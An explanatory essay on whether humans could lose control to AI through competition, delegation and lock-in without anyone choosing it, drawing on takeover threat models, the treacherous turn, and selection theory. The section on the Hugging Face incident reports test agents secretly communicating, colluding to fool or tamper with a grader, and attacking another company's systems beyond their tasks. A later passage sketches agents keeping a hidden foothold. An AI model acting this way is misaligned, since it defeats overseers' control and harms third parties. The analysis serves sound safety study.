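# Can AI take over without anyone choosing it? Selection pressure, lock-in and the argument that nobody is deciding

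## The claim and the background it needs

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humans could lose control of their future to AI systems even if nobody wanted or chose that outcome and no machine rebelled. Companies and states that built AI faster and handed more decisions to it would outcompete the rest, which would copy them or shrink. Eventually people would depend on the machines too heavily to take the decisions back. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, write that humanity could drift into such a state and that the drift "may not require any conscious decision".

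The result can be called takeover or disempowerment, and the two terms differ in scope. Takeover means that AI systems come to hold the decisive power over humanity's future. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whoever or whatever gains it. One question here is whether "takeover" also requires an agent that seizes the power.

### Two familiar stories and a third

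Most accounts of AI takeover have a culprit, and in the best-known one it is an AI system whose aims conflict with those of its developers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the usual version, which researchers call a treacherous turn. The system behaves well while humans can still retrain it or switch it off, because showing its real aims early would invite correction. It acts on those aims once it has enough capability or influence to withstand human resistance. Grey and Segerie compare it to King Lear's elder daughters, who flattered their father until he gave them the kingdom and then turned him out into a storm.

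The other familiar culprit is a ruler, company or small group of people that uses AI to take and keep power. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as malicious use, and one of their examples is using AI for censorship and mass surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly.

The third story ends the same way but has no culprit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control in a footnote. Active loss of control requires AI systems that are able to undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. In passive loss of control, society adopts AI so broadly, and relies on it so much for decisions and other important functions, that human control erodes. This can happen without any system trying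 to escape oversight.

The idea is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter to the editor, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who went on to develop its ideas in the novel *Erewhon*, according to a later article in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was then less than four years old, and Butler applied it to levers, watches and steam engines. Machines descend from earlier machines, and their usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," Butler wrote. In the letter, machines come to rule without planning to and without people wanting a master. People improve machines because it is in their interest, and every year more of them spend their lives tending the machines. Butler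 expected the new rulers to treat people kindly, much as people treat their horses and dogs, because machines would still need humans to feed and repair them. He ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and argues that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

### Agents, delegation and alignment

An AI model on its own answers a prompt. An AI agent uses a model to pursue a goal. It picks a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, reads the result and picks the next step, with little or no human oversight. It can also pass tasks to other agents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in its *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) that organisations are deploying agents rapidly.

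Delegating a decision to an agent means letting the agent's output settle it, and this can happen to different degrees. The agent may recommend while a person decides. It may prepare an action that takes effect only after a person approves it, which is known as having a human in the loop. It may act first, with a person checking a sample afterwards. In the most complete form of delegation, nobody checks, or the person who does has neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree. This can look the same on an organisation chart as checking a sample.

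An AI system is aligned to the extent that it tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, the intentions that count may be those of the developer, the user or society. A system can be misaligned even if nobody meant any harm. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

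An institution can also be aligned or misaligned, depending on whether its actions as a whole serve the people it exists for. It can be misaligned even if each of its parts is sound. Grey and Segerie use "systemic risk" for dangers that arise from how AI systems interact with one another and with markets and governments, even when every system works as its designers intended. They compare this to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many banks made individually reasonable choices that together threatened the entire financial system.

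*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the fullest picture of a misaligned institution. In its story, the Production Web, competing companies adopt software that automates management and then nearly every other job, and they come to trade mostly with each other. Each company, loosely speaking, maximises production in its own industry. Goods are cheap and plentiful, but the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up land, water and air that humans need but machines do not. Critch retells the story with software replacing the engineers before the managers, and again with the banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed by the companies, and the ending stays the same. Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process",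 meaning that it tends to run its course whichever agents carry out which steps.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and are some months behind. Other companies are competing too. A safety index from the summer of 2025, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, also graded xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

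### An invented firm

Suppose a company called Marlow insures cargo. It starts with an AI agent that drafts settlement offers, and a claims handler signs each one, so a claim takes two days. Then a rival lets its agent pay small claims without a signature, and its customers get their money within an hour. Brokers start sending their business to the rival. Marlow's head of claims would rather keep the signatures but drops them for claims under $5,000. A year later, after the rival relaxes its signature requirement further, Marlow drops them for claims under $100,000.

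Pricing is the next job Marlow gives to an agent. Two competitors have agents that reprice every policy overnight, while Marlow's underwriters need a week and win mainly the ships that everyone else has marked as bad risks. The chief underwriter hands pricing to an agent and has a person approve the unusual quotes. By then the large shipping lines buy their cover through their own agents, which take the first acceptable offer, so quotes that wait for approval arrive too late. The operations director removes the approval step. Later, the board lets an agent move capital between lines of business and reads a quarterly summary that another agent writes. The last underwriters who could price a cargo by hand retire, and Marlow does not replace them.

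Identifiable people made each of these decisions, at a known time and for reasons that most people in their position would accept. These are local choices, meaning decisions about one's own next step. But nobody decided that cargo insurance should run without effective human control. Marlow's board could have refused for Marlow and lost its customers, but it had no say over its rivals, whose boards were under the same pressure to keep up with competitors, including Marlow. Nobody made an outcome choice, meaning a decision that the overall result should come about, made by someone able to decide it.

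### The argument in five premises

The general argument extends Marlow's story from one industry to the economy, the armed forces and the state. It runs as follows.

1. Actors such as companies and states compete.
2. Those that develop AI faster and delegate more to it win.
3. Those that hold back lose ground.
4. Nobody can bind all the others to hold back.
5. The result becomes hard to reverse.

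Therefore humans can lose control to AI though nobody chose it.

The second premise combines two claims about different groups. Faster development concerns the frontier developers and the governments behind them. More delegation concerns anyone who uses AI, including Marlow, because a firm can delegate a great deal without training a model. Hendrycks and colleagues connect delegation to premise 3 by arguing that a company that declines to adopt AI would fare like a clothing maker that kept its manual looms while others used industrial ones.

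Competition of this sort may have remade human life before. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming, and nobody could choose between the two ways of life on behalf of humanity. Assadi calls a repeat of this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether that future is bad. If the dominant actors could have agreed on a result beforehand as a compromise, Assadi counts it as chosen, even if it leaves all of them somewhat dissatisfied.

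Premise 4 concerns the difficulty of slowing down when rivals may not. In "Automated Warfare", a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders know that automated retaliation could escalate by accident, and they would prefer every country to automate less. They automate anyway because they do not trust their adversaries to refrain. Grey and Segerie describe the same difficulty among companies. A developer may sincerely want to put safety first, but without outside enforcement it cannot credibly promise to keep doing so when a competitor pulls ahead and shareholders object. States can sign an agreement and then secretly break it.

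Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage. A group of states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. The first two would make premise 4 false, while the third would make premise 3 false instead, because those who held back would no longer lose by it.

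From these conditions Assadi derives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, on the assumption that one is inevitable if all three conditions fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who assigned each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones had failed, would get one half cubed, or one in eight. Assadi doesn't recommend a particular figure. The formula is meant to show how confident a person must be about at least one condition to dismiss the possibility.

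The fifth premise is that the trend becomes a lasting condition. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs has become very hard or impossible to reverse, even if most people would prefer another. "Autonomous Economy", a companion story by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes one way this could happen. Once AI systems deal mainly with each other, business moves too fast for people to follow, which gives them a reason to hand over still more. People then have little incentive to learn skills that the machines already have, and they lose the capacity to look after and govern themselves. Some come to believe that certain AI systems deserve rights, which rules out switching those systems off. Marlow's retired underwriters are a small example of the same thing. If premise 5 were false, people could let the process run and reverse it if they disliked the result.

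"How competition selects among firms and states" tests premises 1 to 3. "Whether AI systems themselves evolve by natural selection" tests premises 2 and 3 again, this time with AI systems as the competitors. One example is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a simulation in which competition shapes the agents' behaviour without any scheming by them. "The argument that nobody is deciding to speed up AI" covers premise 4. "How human influence could fade as AI replaces participation" covers gradual disempowerment, the thesis that human influence over the economy, culture and the state fades step by step. That thesis links the delegation in premise 2 to the loss of control in the conclusion. "How an unchosen outcome could become irreversible" covers premise 5. "What evidence would tell selection from choice" compares the whole argument with the rival explanation that somebody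 did choose. The next section starts with what it means to choose an outcome, because the argument depends on it.

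## What it takes for someone to have chosen an outcome

"Nobody chose it" can mean that nobody intended the result, that nobody foresaw it, that nobody could have prevented it alone, or that there was no body with the power to decide it, such as a board, a parliament or a treaty conference that can take a decision as one. In most cases only some of these are true, but people easily confuse them because in some cases all four are. The spread of farming is probably an example. No band of hunter-gatherers intended a world of farmers, foresaw one or could have prevented it alone, and no body existed that could decide the matter for all of them.

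### Four ordinary cases

| Outcome | Nobody intended it | Nobody foresaw it | Nobody could prevent it alone | No body could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekday traffic jam | True | False | True of drivers | False where a city can charge for the road |
| An overfished sea | True | Usually false | True of crews | True only in some waters |
| An arms race whose dangers all sides see | True | False | Doubtful | False if the rivals can make a treaty |
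| Layoffs by a board that follows the market | False | False | False | False |

The drivers in the jam all expected it, and some left home early to allow for it. A driver who stays at home shortens the queue by only one car. But a city can charge drivers to enter its centre, as London has since 2003. A council that debates such a charge and votes it down has decided something about the jam, even though no driver has.

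For fishing, the answer in the last column depends on where the boats fish. Within 200 nautical miles of its coast, a state has the right to limit the catch. Farther out, states have to agree on a limit with one another, and a boat that stays in harbour leaves its fish to the others. People can also create a decision-making body where there was none. Assadi's example is Alanya, a fishing community in Turkey, in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats did not get in each other's way. They drew lots for starting places, moved one spot along every day, and monitored and enforced the system themselves. So anyone who claims that no body could decide also has to show that the people involved could not have formed one.

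The arms race is rated "doubtful" because it has so few participants. If two states are arming against each other, either can end the race by stopping, but not on terms it would accept, since the other may carry on. They can still decide the outcome together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.

Directors who lay off a third of their staff because competitors have done so are choosing those layoffs, though they often say that the market decided. The market made the alternative expensive, but the board saw what would happen to the staff and could have voted for lower profits. The directors have a better excuse if refusing meant bankruptcy within the year. The board did not choose unemployment across the industry, which would have been much the same without its layoffs. An industry-wide outcome can therefore be one that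 nobody chose, even when companies chose their own layoffs.

The claim that nobody foresaw the danger of AI is false. Samuel Butler described it in a letter in 1863. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The claim that nobody intended the result is more likely to be true, but it establishes little, because a drunk driver doesn't intend to crash either.

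The argument in five premises depends on the claim that no person or group could decide, which is roughly its fourth premise. If nobody can make an outcome choice, then nobody makes one, even if everyone clearly sees the result coming. The executives' statement is weaker because it is only about acting alone, and five companies that cannot slow down separately may still be able to do so together.

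### Patterns that nobody planned

Philosophers use the term "invisible-hand explanation", after Adam Smith's phrase, for an account of how a pattern can arise without a planner. The classic analysis is Ullmann-Margalit's *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978). Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, credits that article with bringing the notion into philosophy and distinguishing an "aggregate" form from a "functional-evolutionary" one.

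An aggregate explanation accounts for an outcome by adding up many separate actions. The economist Carl Menger explained money this way. Under barter, a person with a goat to sell may not find anyone who both has grain and wants a goat. It makes sense for that person to accept salt, which more people want, and trade it for grain later. Everyone who does this makes salt a little easier to pass on, which gives the next person more reason to accept it. Eventually everyone accepts salt and it becomes money, though none of them set out to invent money.

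A functional-evolutionary explanation accounts for why something lasts by what it does for those who have it. Suppose an insurer stops requiring human signatures on small claims because its head of claims read an enthusiastic article. If faster payment wins customers, the practice will last and spread regardless of why the insurer adopted it.

A pattern can begin without anyone choosing it and later continue because people choose to keep it, which limits what "nobody chose it" can excuse. Money may have begun without any decision, but legislatures and central banks now decide a great deal about it. Similarly, an AI-run industry might arise without a plan and then continue because a government considered it and chose to leave it alone.

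An invisible-hand explanation also doesn't make the separate steps any less deliberate. At Marlow, the invented cargo insurer, managers thought carefully about each signature they removed. Even a good invisible-hand explanation shows only that a pattern could have arisen without a planner. Two petrol stations on the same street may charge the same price because each owner watches the other's sign or because the owners agreed on it, and a customer can't tell which from the prices alone.

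### Boards, crowds and many hands

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit distinguish groups that can decide things from groups that cannot. A group that can decide, which they call a group agent, has a view of how things are, a view of how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A company with a working board meets these conditions, and so does a state. The drivers in a traffic jam do not, and neither does an industry as a whole unless its members set up a body that can speak and act for them.

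List and Pettit also show that a group's decision can differ from what its members think. Suppose Marlow's board has three directors and requires human approval of quotes. The board will remove the approval step if the AI agent makes fewer errors than the reviewers, waiting for approval is losing customers, and the law allows the change.

| | Fewer errors? | Losing customers? | Lawful? | Remove the step? |
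|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director doubts a different condition, so all three oppose removing the step. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the board votes on the conditions and then applies its policy, it will remove the step against every director's judgement. Although in one sense nobody chose this, the board plainly did in another, and it would be odd to excuse the company because its directors disagreed about the reasons.

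Large organisations raise a different difficulty. So many people contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He rejected both simply blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together. He argued that individual officials are responsible if their acts or omissions helped to cause the result and they were not acting in ignorance or under compulsion.

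In the problem of many hands, an organisation has decided something, but outsiders cannot work out whose decision it was. An industry-wide drift is different because perhaps no organisation decided on it. A company that confuses the two gets an undeserved excuse, because pointing out that the whole industry is moving the same way doesn't identify who inside the company approved its own move.

McKee argues that organisations like Marlow give control away one delegation at a time and arrange themselves so that nobody is in a position to refuse. For McKee, control requires a person who can notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and who stands to lose something by keeping quiet. By that standard, the board's own choices led Marlow to lose control of its pricing when its last underwriters retired, because nobody left at the company could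 tell a bad price from a good one.

McKee also examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This counts against the excuse that a company can do nothing until everybody moves. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample includes only mechanisms that left a record. Rules whose inventors adopted them alone and lost the business as a result would be harder to find.

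### Whether failing to stop something counts as choosing it

Suppose insurers are dropping human signatures on large cargo claims, and a regulator could require them. If the regulator never noticed the change, it failed at its job but did not choose anything. If it noticed, discussed a rule and then did nothing, it chose to let the signatures disappear.

The regulator may accept the result without wanting it, because it thinks a rule would drive the business abroad and leave everyone worse off. Ethicists have long distinguished between intending a result and merely foreseeing and accepting it, and the difference may well affect how much blame people deserve. But accepting a foreseen result is still a decision, though a weaker one than deciding to bring it about, so it is false to say that nobody decided.

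The power to intervene has to be real, though. Governments haven't chosen all the effects of computing just because they could in theory outlaw computers. A reasonable test is whether bodies in a similar position sometimes intervene despite the drawbacks, as cities do when they charge for roads and states do when they limit fishing catches.

Governments also set up competition on purpose. Assadi does not count businesses competing for customers, or politicians competing for votes, as signs of an evolutionary future if somebody set up the competition deliberately and for a reason. This seems right about the competition itself, but it is less clear for the results. A legislature that opened up the insurance market to lower premiums chose a process, but that doesn't mean it chose insurance without human control, which may never have come up in the debate. Once legislators see that result and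 leave it in place, they are in the same position as the regulator.

The case is harder when several actors could have stopped something together but never met. If five AI companies could form a body with the power to slow them down but don't, there is no body that could have chosen the outcome or failed to prevent it. Each company has made only local choices, such as not proposing talks or not answering another company's proposal. Strictly speaking, nobody chose the outcome, though the companies may still deserve blame for it.

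### Whether "take over" needs an agent

A general can take over a country by seizing power, a new manager can take over a department by receiving it from someone entitled to hand it over, and ivy can take over a garden just by growing. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "takeover" only in the first sense, for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. Bales separately mentions that widespread use of AI might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, which on this usage would be a form of disempowerment but not a takeover.

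Bales divides human disempowerment into three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach who assigns positions and training with the players' consent, and for their benefit, has power over them but doesn't dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

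These kinds of power differ in whether someone has to gain what humans lose. Humans can't be dominated unless someone or something dominates them. But one person can gain the power to do things without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while everyone else also becomes able to do more. Bales uses this to argue that AI systems gaining power doesn't by itself imply that humans lose it, since AI might gain only the power to do things. Conversely, humans could lose their influence over civilisation without any machine gaining a plan for it. Ten thousand systems for pricing, lending and purchasing could together determine what gets built without any of them having a view about what ought to be built.

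Such systems would have goals but no plan to rule. A stock-trading system might aim to give advice on a single trade within the next minute, or it might aim to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Bales argues that only broad, unlimited goals like the second give a system much reason to control civilisation. Systems with narrow goals would be unlikely to disenfranchise humans much, even if they had power over them.

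Bales allows an exception in the notes, however. Many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise humans without aiming to. If each took a few resources, the combined effect could resemble a plague of locusts. Bales sets this possibility aside because the interactions would need a paper of their own. The argument about unchosen takeover depends on this possibility, so the philosophical work on seizure leaves that argument largely untested.

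Agents with ordinary goals might also come to want power, because power helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines it with a model in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and always takes the branch with the highest expected value by its own standards. Let *L*(*t*) be the set of prospects still open to the agent if it takes branch *t*, and let *u* measure how much it values each prospect. The branch is then worth the best prospect it contains:

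*u*(*t*) = the maximum of *u*(*l*) over all *l* in *L*(*t*)

If branch A gives an agent every prospect that branch B does, plus others, A is worth at least as much as B whatever the agent wants, because adding prospects to a set cannot lower the value of the best one. But real options often make some prospects available and rule out others. An agent may have to choose between a larger budget and wider permissions, and nobody can predict which it will prefer without knowing its goals. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may have little predictive value. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

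That condition connects the story of drift with the story of seizure, because a process that nobody chose could lead to AI agents that choose to take over. An agent that sets freight rates has no way to rule anything, so its goal gives it little reason to try. If competition had already led people to hand such agents most of the economy, the same goal might give them a reason.

Defining takeover by its result leaves open how AI systems came to hold the decisive power. The word suggests a coup and leads people to look for plotters, which is some reason to use it more narrowly, but "seizure" already describes a coup. The broader definition still requires that whatever holds power be able to use it, even if it never does and never planned to have it. If humans could no longer direct civilisation and no AI system or group of systems could direct it either, humans would be disempowered but nothing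 would have taken over.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) presents this as an early example of humans losing control without anyone deciding that they should. On this reading, the agents did not need hostile intentions. They were trying to complete tasks, and they explored the gap between what their designers wanted and what the test rewarded. Fortunato puts the companies in a similar position, since markets and governments reward them for capability and autonomy even if they sincerely want safety. Each decision to delegate can be rational even as human authority becomes a formality. Liability law requires an actor, an action and a harm, so it is hard to apply when thousands of interactions together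 cause the harm.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents behaved during a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own task, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

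The agents soon worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated grader would check how they had obtained it, so they began joint projects to fool or tamper with the grader. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them hoping to learn how the grading worked.

The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Nobody had time to check the sorting carefully, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The agents' recorded reasoning is better evidence on whether they decided anything. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. One refused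 to take part, and another avoided the actions it thought could do the most damage but continued with the rest.

Agents joined the attack knowingly and were organised, unlike drivers in a traffic jam, who each mind their own business and cause the jam without meaning to. One agent with a large budget acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Agents developed shared signals for holding or vetoing a step, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the coordinator a "boss" at the head of a sprawling hierarchy. The coordinator's direct share of assignments was modest, but agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had received work that traced back to it. The group comes close to meeting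 List and Pettit's conditions for being an agent, since it had a common aim, a partly mistaken picture of the grader, and ways of acting on both.

Fortunato is right that none of this required hostility. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But an agent can choose to do something without hostility, just as a burglar can decide to break into a house without disliking its owner.

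The humans' part in the incident fits Fortunato's reading better. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know that they were doing so. But OpenAI launched the test and needed no rival's consent to stop it, so the incident is a weak example of an outcome that no organization could decide. It looks more like the problem of many hands inside a single company, where some of the contributors were AI agents.

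It is less clear to what extent OpenAI could have foreseen this. Greenblatt notes that, by the company's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation did not cover those episodes or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

Cotra (2026), another investigator, gives a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though no measurement supports this impression. Cotra describes a plausible course of events in which agents keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and draw newer models into their group. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work, and governments and armed forces come to depend on the resulting systems. This is a useful example of how agents could seize power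 deliberately while the people involved only delegate work in the ordinary way.

### Farming and industry were not chosen either

A sceptic can object that the argument also applies to past changes that nobody chose, such as farming and the industrial revolution. If an unchosen future is a catastrophe, people have been living in one for thousands of years. The economist Robin Hanson has long held that nobody has ever had deliberate control over the course of history. On that view, AI cannot take that control away from humanity.

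Assadi accepts much of this but points to exceptions that have lasted. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restriction probably makes them somewhat less competitive. Constitutions and religions have shaped societies for centuries, although they are not obviously the most competitive arrangements.

Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary, partly for a reason taken from Hanson. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can do things that bring no advantage. If growth reaches a limit and population keeps rising, incomes could fall back towards subsistence and people would lose that freedom. Technology also changes so fast at present that competition has little time to eliminate practices poorly suited to it. Competition would have time to do this if technology stabilised.

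The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* takes a position between Hanson's and the view that people are in charge. It argues that humans steer well on a small or medium scale, but badly over generations because they understand too little, care mostly about the near term and struggle to cooperate. They plan buildings, run vaccination campaigns and have eradicated smallpox. Factory farming is one of the essay's examples of bad steering. Many people wanted meat and markets supplied it, which created a system that many find repugnant.

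All three obstacles are matters of degree, so they could shrink. The essay defines a "Choice Transition" as the point at which some powerful actor or coalition sees far enough ahead, cares enough about the distant future and coordinates well enough to control which new forces arise in the world. Its best guess is that this is very likely to happen eventually and unlikely ever to reverse. It bases this on several forces that push in this direction. Technology, and AI above all, could improve foresight and coordination. Those who care about the distant future are more likely than others to spend resources on shaping what later generations want. Job losses to AI could also concentrate power in fewer hands, which would make coordination easier. The essay doesn't measure any of these forces, so its "very likely" rests on judgement.

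The sceptic's objection refutes the inference that a future is bad because nobody chose it, but Assadi does not draw that inference. The objection does not weaken the claim that humans could lose control without choosing to. If anything, the history of farming supports that claim.

AI might still differ from farming. People still did the work and made the decisions after farming spread, but AI could replace them in both. AI could also give people means of choosing that they have always lacked. Software assistants could negotiate far more agreements than diplomats have time for, and AI inspectors could check that a rival is keeping a promise without revealing its other secrets. Assadi adds that advanced AI systems could preserve a society's values indefinitely, because they can correct copying errors, don't have to die, and might be reset if their goals drift. Assadi would say humanity had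 chosen its future if some group of humans decided the systems' goals. This standard is easy to meet, because the group could be the board of one company, and most of humanity would then have had no more say than the hunter-gatherers did.

AI could equally remove choices that people have now. *On the emergence of history's reins* points out that a company today can act on its owners' values and still survive, partly because its competitors cannot expand overnight and partly because they too employ people with consciences. Competitors run by AI might not be limited in either way.

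AI development also involves far fewer decision-makers than the spread of farming did. Farming spread over thousands of years through countless small groups, and most of them never knew that the others existed. A handful of companies, under a few governments, train the most capable AI models, and the people in charge know one another and have publicly described the danger. They could at least meet and agree to hold back, which the first farmers could not do. Whether any of them could keep to such an agreement depends on how much they would lose to competitors who didn't.

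## How competition selects among firms and states

The loss a company would face by handing fewer decisions to AI depends on how competition affects it. Its rivals may outgrow it, or its managers may fear that and change course first. Either process can raise the share of decisions that an industry hands to AI. The first can do so even if no company changes its policy.

### Success without foresight

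The economist Armen Alchian described that first process in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, but managers who can't foresee the results of their decisions don't know which decision would be most profitable. Alchian argued that economists didn't need this assumption, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

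Alchian imagines travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. An observer might call them wise, though they were only lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes route.

In a second example, closer to the argument about AI, wages rise and an economist asks every employer whether they have cut staff in response. They all truthfully say no. But firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm comes to use fewer workers per machine, though no firm has changed. By the same reasoning, AI could come to make a larger share of the insurance industry's decisions even if every insurer in a survey truthfully denied having handed more decisions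 to it.

Success in this process depends on being better than actual competitors. As Alchian puts it, the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner even if everyone loafs. So competition can favour heavy delegation only if some firm tries it. Success can also come from luck, and more often when the future is hard to predict. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have no special merit, and one that has run for five years on unchecked AI decisions may only have been lucky. Its competitors are likely to copy it anyway, because people imitate visible success when they can't work out the best policy themselves.

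Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, gave that role to routines, the settled ways a firm sets prices, hires people or approves a payment. Firms in their theory look for ways to increase profit, but they don't find the best possible policies and mostly keep the routines they have. When a profitable firm expands, more of the industry follows its routines.

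Selection among organisations requires that their policies differ, that the differences last, and that they affect which organisations survive or grow. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated similar conditions for natural selection in general, so they can also apply to AI models. Marlow and its competitors, the invented cargo insurers, met all three conditions when some required human signatures, others didn't, and brokers preferred the insurers that paid faster. If the insurers had changed their rules every month, no rule would have lasted long enough to help an insurer grow. If brokers had cared only about price, and signatures had cost almost nothing, insurers with and without them would have done equally well.

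### The Price equation

A formula that George Price published in 1970 for population genetics separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes an average. For firms that are all the same size at the start, it reads:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

- *z* is the trait of interest in one firm, here the share of its decisions that it delegates to AI, from 0 to 1.
- *z̄* is the average of *z* across the industry, with each firm counted in proportion to its size, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average over one period.
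- *w* is a firm's growth factor, its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start. A firm that closes has a *w* of 0.
- *w̄* is the average growth factor.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and delegation. To find it, take each firm's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two, and average the products. It is positive if firms that delegate more tend to grow more.
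- Δ*z* is the change in a firm's own delegation during the period.
- E means the average over all firms.

The first term is the effect of selection. Biologists call the second the transmission term because it covers changes between a parent and its offspring. For firms, it covers changes within each firm.

Take three firms of equal size that keep their policies fixed.

| Firm | Decisions delegated | Growth factor | Share of industry before | Share of industry after |
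|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 36.7% |

The average growth factor is 1.0 and average delegation starts at 0.50. Firm A is 0.1 below average in growth and 0.3 below in delegation, so the product of its two differences is 0.03. Firm C is above average by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.03, and firm B's is 0. The average of the three products is 0.02, so selection raises average delegation from 0.50 to 0.52. The last column gives the same answer: 0.300 × 0.2 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.367 × 0.8 = 0.52.

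If the managers of each firm also raise delegation by 0.1 during the period, the second term is 0.1 and the average rises by 0.12, to 0.62. Selection accounts for one sixth of that rise, or 0.02.

The first term, the covariance, equals the selection gradient (how steeply growth rises with delegation) multiplied by the variance of delegation (how widely the firms differ). Here growth rises by 0.1 for every 0.3 of delegation, so the gradient is one third. The variance is 0.06, so the covariance is 0.02. If all three firms delegated exactly half of their decisions, the variance would be zero and selection would have no effect, however strongly they competed.

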